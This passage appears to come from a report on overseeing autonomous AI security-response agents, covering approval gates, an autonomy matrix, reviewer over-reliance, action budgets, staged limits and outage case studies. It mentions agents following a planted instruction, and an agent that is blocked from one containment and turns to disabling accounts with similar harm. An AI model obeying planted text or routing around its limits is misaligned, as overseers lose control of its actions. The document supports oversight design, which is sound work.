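Others would reserve approval for consequential actions. Slankamenac told IT-Online that he would let an agent isolate a single computer with little or no approval, require approval for some actions that reach further or are harder to reverse, and forbid others. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders gave similar advice at another conference. This approach makes the best use of reviewers' time, but somebody has to classify the targets correctly, and an account like the payroll program's is easy to miss.

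A third group would let agents act under supervision, with people able to step in. Bugal of Sophos told PCQuest that some decisions need direct approval while others can be made under human supervision. He recommends closely reviewing an autonomous system's past decisions during its first 90 to 180 days. ASIS's *The Authority Gap* (2026) goes further, arguing that people should audit the rules that govern agents instead of individual actions, because automation bias makes individual checks unreliable.

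Supervision works only if someone can stop the agent quickly. ISACA's *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here* (2026) reports a 2026 poll in which 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. Another 32 percent thought they could do it within 60 minutes. The identity server cascade took 15 minutes. The first isolation took effect almost at once, so a supervisor could not have prevented it, but they would have had about ten minutes to stop the second agent from disabling 400 accounts.

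Requiring approval only for consequential actions seems the best of the three options for an agent that is usually right, because reviewers spend their time where a mistake would do serious damage. Supervision is a useful addition for the remaining actions.

### Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix

An organization that chooses this approach has to record which actions need approval and who gives it. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Lenny Zeltser, August 2026) provides a framework for this. The organization decides separately for each kind of action, because one agent may be able to read every mailbox safely but do lasting harm by deleting a single message.

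Zeltser divides actions into five classes:

- Read covers querying data such as logs and mailboxes.
- Write covers changes the agent can undo itself, such as disabling an account.
- Send covers communication outside the team.
- Spend covers money, API credits and quotas.
- Delete covers removing something that people can recover only from a backup, if at all.

Each class then gets one of five levels of autonomy, which Zeltser adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars:

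| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L0 Manual | A person does all the work |
| L1 Advisory | The AI recommends and drafts; a person acts |
| L2 Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves |
| L3 Conditional | The AI acts within set limits; a person handles exceptions |
| L4 Independent | The AI acts; a person audits afterward |

In a summary for SANS, Zeltser calls the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority, because Conditional is the first level at which an agent can act without approval for each action.

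The matrix has a row for each workflow in which a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. Besides the autonomy levels, a row names the person who answers for the agent's actions and the gate, meaning the point at which someone can approve, override or reverse an action. It also describes the harm that remains possible and the events that would reopen the decision. For the finance alert, a row might look like this:

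| Part of the row | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read at L4; Write at L3 for laptops and ordinary accounts, L2 for servers and administrators; Delete at L0 |
| Accountable person | The head of security operations |
| Gate | The night-shift lead approves server isolations; the on-call engineer covers |
| Residual risk | An ordinary-looking account may run an essential program |
| Reevaluation trigger | Two reversed actions in a quarter, a new model, or six months |

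The example divides the Write class by target because the class alone is too broad for containment. Isolating a laptop and isolating the identity server are both reversible changes. Zeltser covers this with a separate rule that requires approval for any action that has a wide blast radius or can't be undone quickly, however confident the AI sounds.

The trigger of two reversals is one of Zeltser's examples, and it is much stricter than Slankamenac's tolerance for mistakes in one or two percent of actions. An agent taking ten actions a day would make 9 to 18 mistakes a quarter at that rate. A company could reasonably use Slankamenac's figure for laptops and Zeltser's for servers.

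Every grant of autonomy also has an expiration date, so an agent doesn't keep its authority indefinitely without review. The matrix is only a record, and Zeltser notes that software settings or a manual check must enforce each row.

### Can better reviews catch more mistakes?

One remedy is to show the reviewer what depends on the target. When the agent proposed isolating the file server, the night analyst's screen could have listed payroll and the warehouse system as depending on it. Research suggests that the kind of information matters. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which explanations made people accept more advice, right or wrong, while links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or over-reliance when they predicted incomes and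 criminal reoffending.

If a list of dependencies comes from the company's own records and not from the agent, it is more like a source than an explanation. The analyst could use it to judge how much harm a mistake would do, but not whether isolating the server was a mistake. The list would also be wrong wherever the dependency graph was incomplete.

The design of the screen considerably affected how accurately people judged alerts in a small test. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each judge 16 simulated alerts with AI recommendations. They were right 65 percent of the time when the screen showed only the AI's confidence, 71 percent when it gave a written reason, 78 percent when it stated what would have changed the AI's recommendation, and 82 percent when it showed the confidence with further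 detail on request. No group worked without AI advice, so the study can't show whether any of the designs was better than no advice.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The analyst would look at the logs, say which machine she would isolate, if any, and only then see the agent's proposal. This takes longer, so it makes sense mainly for shared servers. Anthropic similarly hides the agent's own explanations from its approval software, because they might lead the software to allow a bad action.

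A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 200 daily proposals involve critical systems, and one of those 20 is wrong each day. A single reviewer who catches 60 percent of wrong actions would let one through every two and a half days on average. Adding a second, independent reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce that to about one every six days, for 80 minutes of extra work a day. If the second reviewer made mostly the same mistakes and caught only 20 percent of what the first missed, a wrong action would get through about every three days.

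Anthropic's test suggests that checks often miss the same things. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that its software missed, or about 5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent overall. The second reviewer should therefore work from different evidence, such as the company's maintenance schedule, and should not see the first reviewer's decision.

Zeltser also recommends having someone recheck a sample of approvals. In the example with 200 proposals, reviewers approve 194 actions, four of them wrong. Rechecking 20 approvals a day has about a 36 percent chance of including at least one of the wrong ones, and about an 89 percent chance over five days. By the time of the recheck, the affected people may have complained, which makes the mistakes easier to recognize. Rechecking comes too late to prevent those actions, but it can show which targets or reviewers need more care.

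To measure the catch rate, a company could copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a wrong proposal that the software will never carry out. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 such proposals, the measured rate of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Conditions for useful approval

Approval works best when reviewers receive few enough proposals to examine each one properly. A company could require approval only for actions on critical systems and administrators' accounts, and let the agent handle ordinary laptops by itself if it is accurate enough. If most of the agent's proposals are wrong, the company should improve the agent or filter its alerts before asking people to review its proposals.

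The action also has to be able to wait for approval. Sometimes a smaller step can give the person more time to decide. In the finance example, the agent could block the rented server's address without approval, which might stop the copying while the analyst decides whether to isolate the file server. If the intruder switched to another address, the analyst would have to decide faster, but she would also know that the intruder was probably not a contractor.

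The reviewer needs evidence that the agent didn't select, such as a list of approved maintenance or a phone number for the server's owner. She also needs the authority to refuse and a named colleague who covers when she is away. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected the AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. Refusing a proposal should therefore be as easy as approving it and shouldn't require filling in a long form.

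If nobody answers an approval request, the default should depend on the target. An agent might isolate a laptop after two minutes but leave a shared server connected and call the next person on the list. If a company tests its reviewers with planted wrong proposals and they catch only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, it would be safer to remove the agent's permission to isolate the company's most important servers than to rely on the reviewers.

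## Whether limits on the number and reach of actions are enough

Even if reviewers approve most of the wrong proposals they see, a company can still give an agent an action budget, which is an enforced limit on the number, rate or total reach of the actions it may take without further authorization. The limit applies whether or not the agent's actions are correct, so nobody has to recognize a mistake for it to work. For example, an agent allowed to isolate five computers can't isolate a sixth without authorization.

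The limit has to be enforced outside the model. Slankamenac told IT-Online that an agent will probably obey a written instruction not to disable privileged accounts without approval, but that a really important rule belongs in the agent's permissions. Likewise, a budget should be a counter in the console that carries out the isolations, or in a program in front of it, rather than a sentence in the agent's prompt.

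### Kinds of budget

- A count cap limits how many containment actions can be in force at once.
- A rate cap limits how many the agent can take in a period such as an hour.
- A share cap limits the fraction of systems, or of one kind of system, that the agent can contain at once.
- A weighted budget gives each action a weight for the disruption it causes and limits the total.

If n actions are in force and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, a weighted budget of B requires that

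w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≤ B

A program refuses any new action whose weight would push the total above the limit B. Releasing a computer subtracts its weight from the total. If every weight is 1, B caps the number of actions in effect at once.

A rate cap slows an agent down but does not limit how many computers it can isolate in total. At five isolations an hour, an unattended agent could isolate 320 computers between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. Making isolations expire unless they are renewed solves this. If each one lasts four hours without renewal, no more than 20 computers can be offline at once. Renewal has to require new evidence or a person's decision, because if the agent renews every isolation automatically, none of them expire in practice.

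The counter also has to include orders that have not yet taken effect. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, Microsoft Defender keeps trying for up to three days to isolate a computer that is offline. If a company counted only completed isolations, its agent could send orders to isolate 200 offline laptops on Friday evening without reaching its limit, and the laptops would lose their connection as people opened them on Monday.

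### Five isolations an hour in a company of 500

Suppose a company has 500 computers, nearly all of them employees' laptops. Its agent may isolate up to five an hour and needs no approval.

A harmless software update triggers alerts on 200 laptops, and the agent wrongly classifies them all as infected. The limit of five isolations per hour blocks the sixth, so 195 people keep working. If nobody investigates, five more laptops go offline every hour, but the company has most of a day to notice.

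On another day, the agent isolates the identity server. This locks out the whole company but uses only one of the five isolations allowed per hour.

Then ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, infects one laptop and spreads. The number of infected computers doubles every ten minutes, so after an hour it is 2⁶, or 64. If n computers are infected and the agent isolates k of them, the attack loses only the time it needs to grow back from n − k to n:

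delay = 10 minutes × log₂(n ÷ (n − k))

Isolating five computers delays the outbreak by about 14 minutes when eight are infected, but by only about 70 seconds when 64 are. The agent can end the outbreak only if it acts within roughly the first 23 minutes, while no more than five computers are infected. If it leaves three infected, 192 will be infected by the time it can act again.

| Event | Result with five isolations an hour | What would help | What that costs |
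|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm on 200 laptops | Five people offline in the first hour | The cap is enough at first; expiry prevents a slow buildup | Expiry also reconnects computers that really are infected |
| Identity server isolated | Everyone locked out | A weighted budget or a protected-asset list | A real attack on the server continues until a person acts |
| Fast ransomware | The attack outruns the cap | A limit that grows in stages | A false alarm can grow too, if the checks miss it |

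### Weights and who sets them

The company could weight each action by the number of people it would stop from working. Isolating a laptop would count as 1, and isolating the identity server as 500. With a budget of 20, the agent could isolate 20 laptops by itself but never the identity server.

Adding up weights works badly when one system can replace another. Each of the two sign-in servers in the earlier example would have a weight close to zero, so the agent could isolate both. The program has to recalculate the weights after every action or enforce a separate rule that keeps at least one sign-in server connected.

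*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software agents, treats autonomy as a privilege that uses up money, acceptable risk and people's attention, and describes the weights on these as "organizational policy, not universal constants". *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run networks and computer systems, similarly holds that whoever deploys an agent, not the model, should calibrate its risk limit. A practical reason is that an agent that mistakes the identity server for an unused test machine would also give that server a weight of nearly zero.

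The limit in that review applies to the probability that a single change breaks a rule, which is a much weaker control than a limit on the total. If each action has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking something, 100 actions have a 63 percent chance of breaking something.

Security staff can use a dependency graph to estimate what a server supports, but they may not know that the warehouse can be offline for an hour on most days but not at all in December. Slankamenac would leave decisions about acceptable downtime to an organization's leaders, but in many organizations the leaders have not yet made them. Zeltser cites the SANS AI survey, in which 39 percent of organizations said their security teams used generative AI informally, without a policy.

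Some systems calculate the limit partly from how easy an action is to reverse. GuardedAct, which repairs faults in server software, gives each possible repair a score:

score = 1 − (b ÷ b_max) × (1 − r)

Here b is the repair's estimated blast radius, b_max is the largest among the repairs being considered, and r is how easily that type of repair can be undone, from 0 to 1. A repair runs automatically if it scores at least 0.6. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), r is 0.9 for returning to earlier settings and 0.1 for a restart, based on 30 human-labeled examples.

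The formula compares repairs with each other rather than with a fixed amount of damage. If the system is considering only one repair, b equals b_max and the score is r. Restarting a program that one person uses would then score 0.1 and wait for approval, while changing settings that the whole company depends on would score 0.9 and run. The restart could pass because the system was also considering something ten times as disruptive. A budget in fixed units, such as people unable to work, does not have this problem.

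Discounting an action because it is reversible also requires evidence that the reversal works. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) argues that having an undo command doesn't by itself justify letting an agent act alone. The organization needs a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it and a tested way of doing so. It also has to protect any work done since and be sure that the action has no permanent effects elsewhere. Disabling the payroll account fails the last condition because restoring the account doesn't undo the missed bank deadline.

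*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that can take only reversible actions by itself and must write a script to undo each one. The paper counts cutting off a user's live session as reversible, although the user may lose unsaved work. Before a containment action runs, the system tries it on a simulated copy of the network to check, for example, whether it would cut off the only working login server. This test would catch the mistake with the identity server if the copy correctly showed what depends on that server.

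### Protected systems

A simpler way to prevent that mistake is a list of targets the agent may not contain without approval. In Defender, customers can exempt accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses from automatic attack disruption. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because it weakens protection. Exempting a device group can also affect automated investigation, so a company that wanted only to prevent isolation might lose more protection than it intended.

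Microsoft's advice has some merit, because the systems a company most wants to keep running are often the ones attackers want. In one case Microsoft describes, Defender stopped an attack on a global company's domain controllers early. If the company had exempted them, the attack would have continued until a person responded. Defender uses more selective blocking on such servers, which is often better than isolating them or leaving them alone. This blocking would also count for much less than full isolation in a weighted budget.

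Selective blocking depends on correct labels. According to trackr.live, if a customer has not marked a server as critical, the software may treat it like an ordinary workstation or do nothing when it should act. The post recommends agreeing on the exemption list with the rest of the business, because the security team can't decide alone which machines must never go offline.

Defender's other safeguards concern the confidence required for an action. Microsoft says it keeps the precision of containment actions at 99 percent or higher, measured on real customer data, and tests new detection methods in audit mode before releasing them gradually. Because the 99 percent is an overall figure, a customer with unusual software could have a much higher share of wrong actions, and a single wrong conclusion could affect many computers. Microsoft says in its documentation that automatic isolation covers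 only devices involved in the incident, but it doesn't mention a cap on their number.

In many real attacks, a cap would not hinder the defense. Microsoft reports that at QNET, a direct-selling company, Defender isolated a compromised computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert, having spent 102 of those seconds reaching its decision. The attack had not spread beyond that computer, so a limit of five computers would have made no difference.

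### Widening the response in stages

The ransomware case needs a limit that can grow. In staged action, an agent contains a few targets, checks the results and is then allowed to contain more. CrowdStrike now releases its updates in similar stages.

Suppose the company's agent may isolate 5 computers, then 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, with five minutes between stages for checks. If it starts when eight computers are infected, it isolates five and leaves three. Five minutes later, those three have become about four, and the agent isolates them all in the second stage. If it starts an hour into the attack, when 64 computers are infected, it needs all six stages and ends the outbreak after another 25 minutes, with about 200 computers isolated. Without any limit, it could have isolated the 64 at once, so the delay would let the attack infect more than 130 extra computers. This assumes that the agent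 recognizes every infected computer immediately, which is optimistic.

The checks have to be able to detect the kind of mistake the agent makes. If the agent isolates the identity server, a test sign-in will fail within a minute, and the system can release the server automatically before many people have lost work. That release must not require a sign-in. But if the agent isolates 200 laptops by mistake, email, payroll and the file server will all keep working. If the checks cover only shared services, the stages will keep growing and all 200 laptops will be offline in 25 minutes, whereas the simple cap would have stopped at five. For laptops, the check should test whether the alarm was right, for example by using a simple program to test whether files on the first five laptops still open.

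In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system in which an agent checks for harm after each use of a tool. If it finds any, it repairs the damage and abandons the task. The system detected more than 90 percent of incidents in tests with coding, household and computer-use agents. However, the agent is checking its own actions, so if it misreads 200 laptops as infected, it will probably see nothing wrong with having isolated the first five.

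### Limits that Amazon and Cloudflare added

Cloud companies have added limits like these after their own automation or staff disconnected too much. None of the following cases involved a response agent or a suspected attack.

On February 28, 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services was looking into a slow billing system for S3, the company's file storage service. The engineer followed an established playbook to remove a few servers but entered one value incorrectly and removed many more. Some of them supported the index that records where every stored file is. Amazon had to restart the index completely, which it had not done in its larger regions for many years. The engineer ran the command at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, and S3 fully recovered at 1:54 p.m., according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017).

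Amazon changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would leave part of the service below its minimum capacity. Both changes were needed because a slow tool can still remove too many servers if nobody stops it, and a minimum alone lets an error remove all the spare capacity at once. A similar minimum would protect the last working identity server, whatever its weight in the budget. Amazon also brought forward plans to divide the index into smaller independent parts, so that one mistake would affect less of it.

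On October 20, 2025, a different Amazon system removed healthy equipment because of a false alarm. Load balancers, which distribute connections among many machines, regularly test those machines and stop using any that fail. While Amazon was recovering from another fault, some machines failed the tests only because their network settings had not arrived yet. The failures eventually triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service, leaving some applications with too little. Engineers began working on the problem at 6:52 a.m. and turned off the failover at 9:36. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) says the company is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in this situation.

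The case is a warning about staged action, because the health tests were wrong. It also shows that a limit on one tool may not cover others. In 2017 Amazon said it was auditing its other operational tools for similar safeguards, but eight years later this automatic process still had no adequate limit.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an outage that began with a cleanup program. Some customers bring their own ranges of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to other networks so that traffic can reach them. The program was supposed to delete only the ranges that customers had asked to remove. Its request left a value blank, so the database returned every range, and the program began deleting them one after another. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had deleted about 1,100 ranges, a quarter of the total.

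That is about 22 ranges a minute. At that rate, the program would have deleted all 4,306 in a little over three hours. A cap of 1 percent would have stopped it after about two minutes, well before engineers knew anything was wrong. Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker, a control that blocks further changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. Signs of trouble in customers' services would also trigger it.

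The number of deletions was a poor guide to the damage. Cloudflare restored about 800 ranges around two and a half hours after the outage began, and many customers could restore their own. About 300 ranges had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers did not finish restoring those settings until 23:03 UTC, more than five hours after the outage began. A weighted budget would have counted the loss of those settings more heavily than a withdrawal that a customer could reverse.

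The faulty program was part of Cloudflare's effort to replace risky manual changes with safer automatic ones. On May 1, the company announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had finished this work. The accounts from both companies show what their engineers expected to help, but not how often the new limits have since stopped a mistake.

### Twenty agents with a cap of five each

If the company runs 20 agents and each may isolate five computers an hour, together they can isolate 100 in an hour, a fifth of the company's computers, without any agent exceeding its limit. This is likely when the agents see the same misleading evidence.

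Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company that could accept $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A sudden price rise gave all the agents a reason to buy. Every order was within its agent's own limits, but in all 300 runs the total exposure exceeded what the company could accept, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times that amount.

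The remedy was a shared budget kept outside the agents. Before each order, a program set aside the loss expected in a bad case, which was 52 percent of the order's value, and refused the order if the total set aside would be too high. With correctly priced orders, the company stayed within its limit in every run. The program has to set the amount aside before the agent acts, because otherwise two agents could both see that four of five allowed isolations were in use and both go ahead.

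Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once losses reached the limit. It worked almost perfectly when loss information arrived immediately. When the information arrived 50 time steps late, a delay as long as the buying rush, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than with no shared control. Cloudflare's planned breaker has an advantage because it can react to the changes themselves before anyone reports a failure.

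The simulation involved money, which is easier to add up than disconnected computers, but the shared trigger seems realistic. Mohammadi analyzed public records of agents that were doing different tasks, and some of these agents had read the same planted instruction. On average, 84 percent of the agents exposed to a given instruction took the same outside action.

The easiest place to put a shared counter for isolations is the endpoint console, since all 20 agents have to use it. The console would not count accounts that the agents disable through the identity system, so a company that wants one budget for both needs a separate program that all the agents must go through. That program can also fail. If it goes offline, the company could let each agent isolate one laptop and take no other action, which would limit the 20 agents to 20 laptops in total.

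### When the budget runs out

False alarms count toward the same hourly cap as real attacks. An agent that makes 30 wrong containments a day, as in the earlier example of a large enterprise, averages 1.25 an hour. If these occur at random, they would reach a cap of five in less than 1% of hours. But a bad software update, or an attacker who sets off a few false alarms before starting the real attack, can reach it in seconds.

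In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance let through only 14 percent of the purchases agents wanted to make during the rush, and ordinary purchases afterward had to wait until the budget renewed. When one group of agents misbehaved, giving each group a separate budget raised another group's completed work from 48 to 89 percent of normal. The company with 500 computers could likewise reserve two of its five isolations for alerts that two unrelated detection methods agree on, but on an ordinary day this would leave the agent only three for everything else.

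Setting the weights too low also causes different problems from setting them too high. When Mohammadi halved the amount set aside for each order, losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs. Quadrupling it kept losses down but let agents spend only 5 percent of what they wanted to. Mohammadi concludes that setting the amounts too high is better. That is sensible for purchases, since a refused order usually means a missed bargain. But a refused isolation can leave ransomware running, so a company has to consider the harm from both errors.

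A limit on actions also needs a rule for what the agent does after a refusal. The system in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) discards a step that would exceed the remaining risk budget, and the agent tries something else. A response agent that couldn't isolate a file server might then start disabling the accounts that use it, which together could do as much harm. A budget that covers both kinds of action would eventually stop this. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) instead replaces an action that costs too much with a safer one chosen in advance, or refers it to a person. For the file server, the replacement could be to block only the suspicious account's connection. Choosing a safer action is harder in security than in purchasing, because doing nothing is not necessarily safe.

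An agent may also not know whether its last action worked. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on this by interrupting tasks after a change has taken effect but before the agent receives confirmation. Isolating a laptop twice does no harm, but a second emergency page to the on-call engineer can't be taken back. The counter should include unconfirmed actions until the console shows that they didn't happen.

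### Budgets together with approval

A cap on the number or rate of actions limits how many wrong actions the agent can take before someone has to intervene, whatever the error. A weighted budget also limits the immediate disruption if the weights are about right. Neither makes the agent more accurate. An agent allowed five isolations an hour can isolate the wrong five laptops every hour, all day, without exceeding its budget. The budget also doesn't limit the harm from attacks that the agent has to leave alone to stay within it.

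The agent could act freely within its budget and ask a person to approve anything more. Reviewers would get far fewer requests than if they had to approve every action, but each request would matter more. In the false alarm, the request might be to isolate the other 195 laptops. Analysts in Bono's trial accepted 54 percent of the agent's false "malicious" verdicts. If the company's reviewer accepted false verdicts at the same rate, an average of about 110 laptops would go offline, compared with five if nobody could extend the budget.

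Each approval should therefore add a fixed amount to the budget rather than remove the limit. If each approval covers 20 more laptops, the same reviewer's first decision would bring the average to about 16. Some of the affected people would probably call the help desk before anyone approved another 20. In Mohammadi's simulation, allowing a limited number of extra purchases restored 93 percent of ordinary activity after the rush, and the program recorded the added risk separately from the normal budget.

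The same arrangement can work against the ransomware if someone is available to approve more actions. Suppose the agent isolates five of eight infected computers and asks permission to isolate 20 more. If someone responds in six minutes, the three remaining infections have grown to four or five, and one approval is enough to isolate them all. If it takes an hour to wake someone, 192 computers are infected, and isolating 20 would delay the spread by only about 90 seconds. A company that can't staff approvals at night needs staged limits or a pre-approved emergency step, such as blocking file sharing between laptops.

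Some mistakes would pass both controls. If nobody has recorded that an ordinary-looking account runs payroll, disabling it has a weight of 1. The agent can then disable it within its budget without asking for approval, which would delay everyone's pay.
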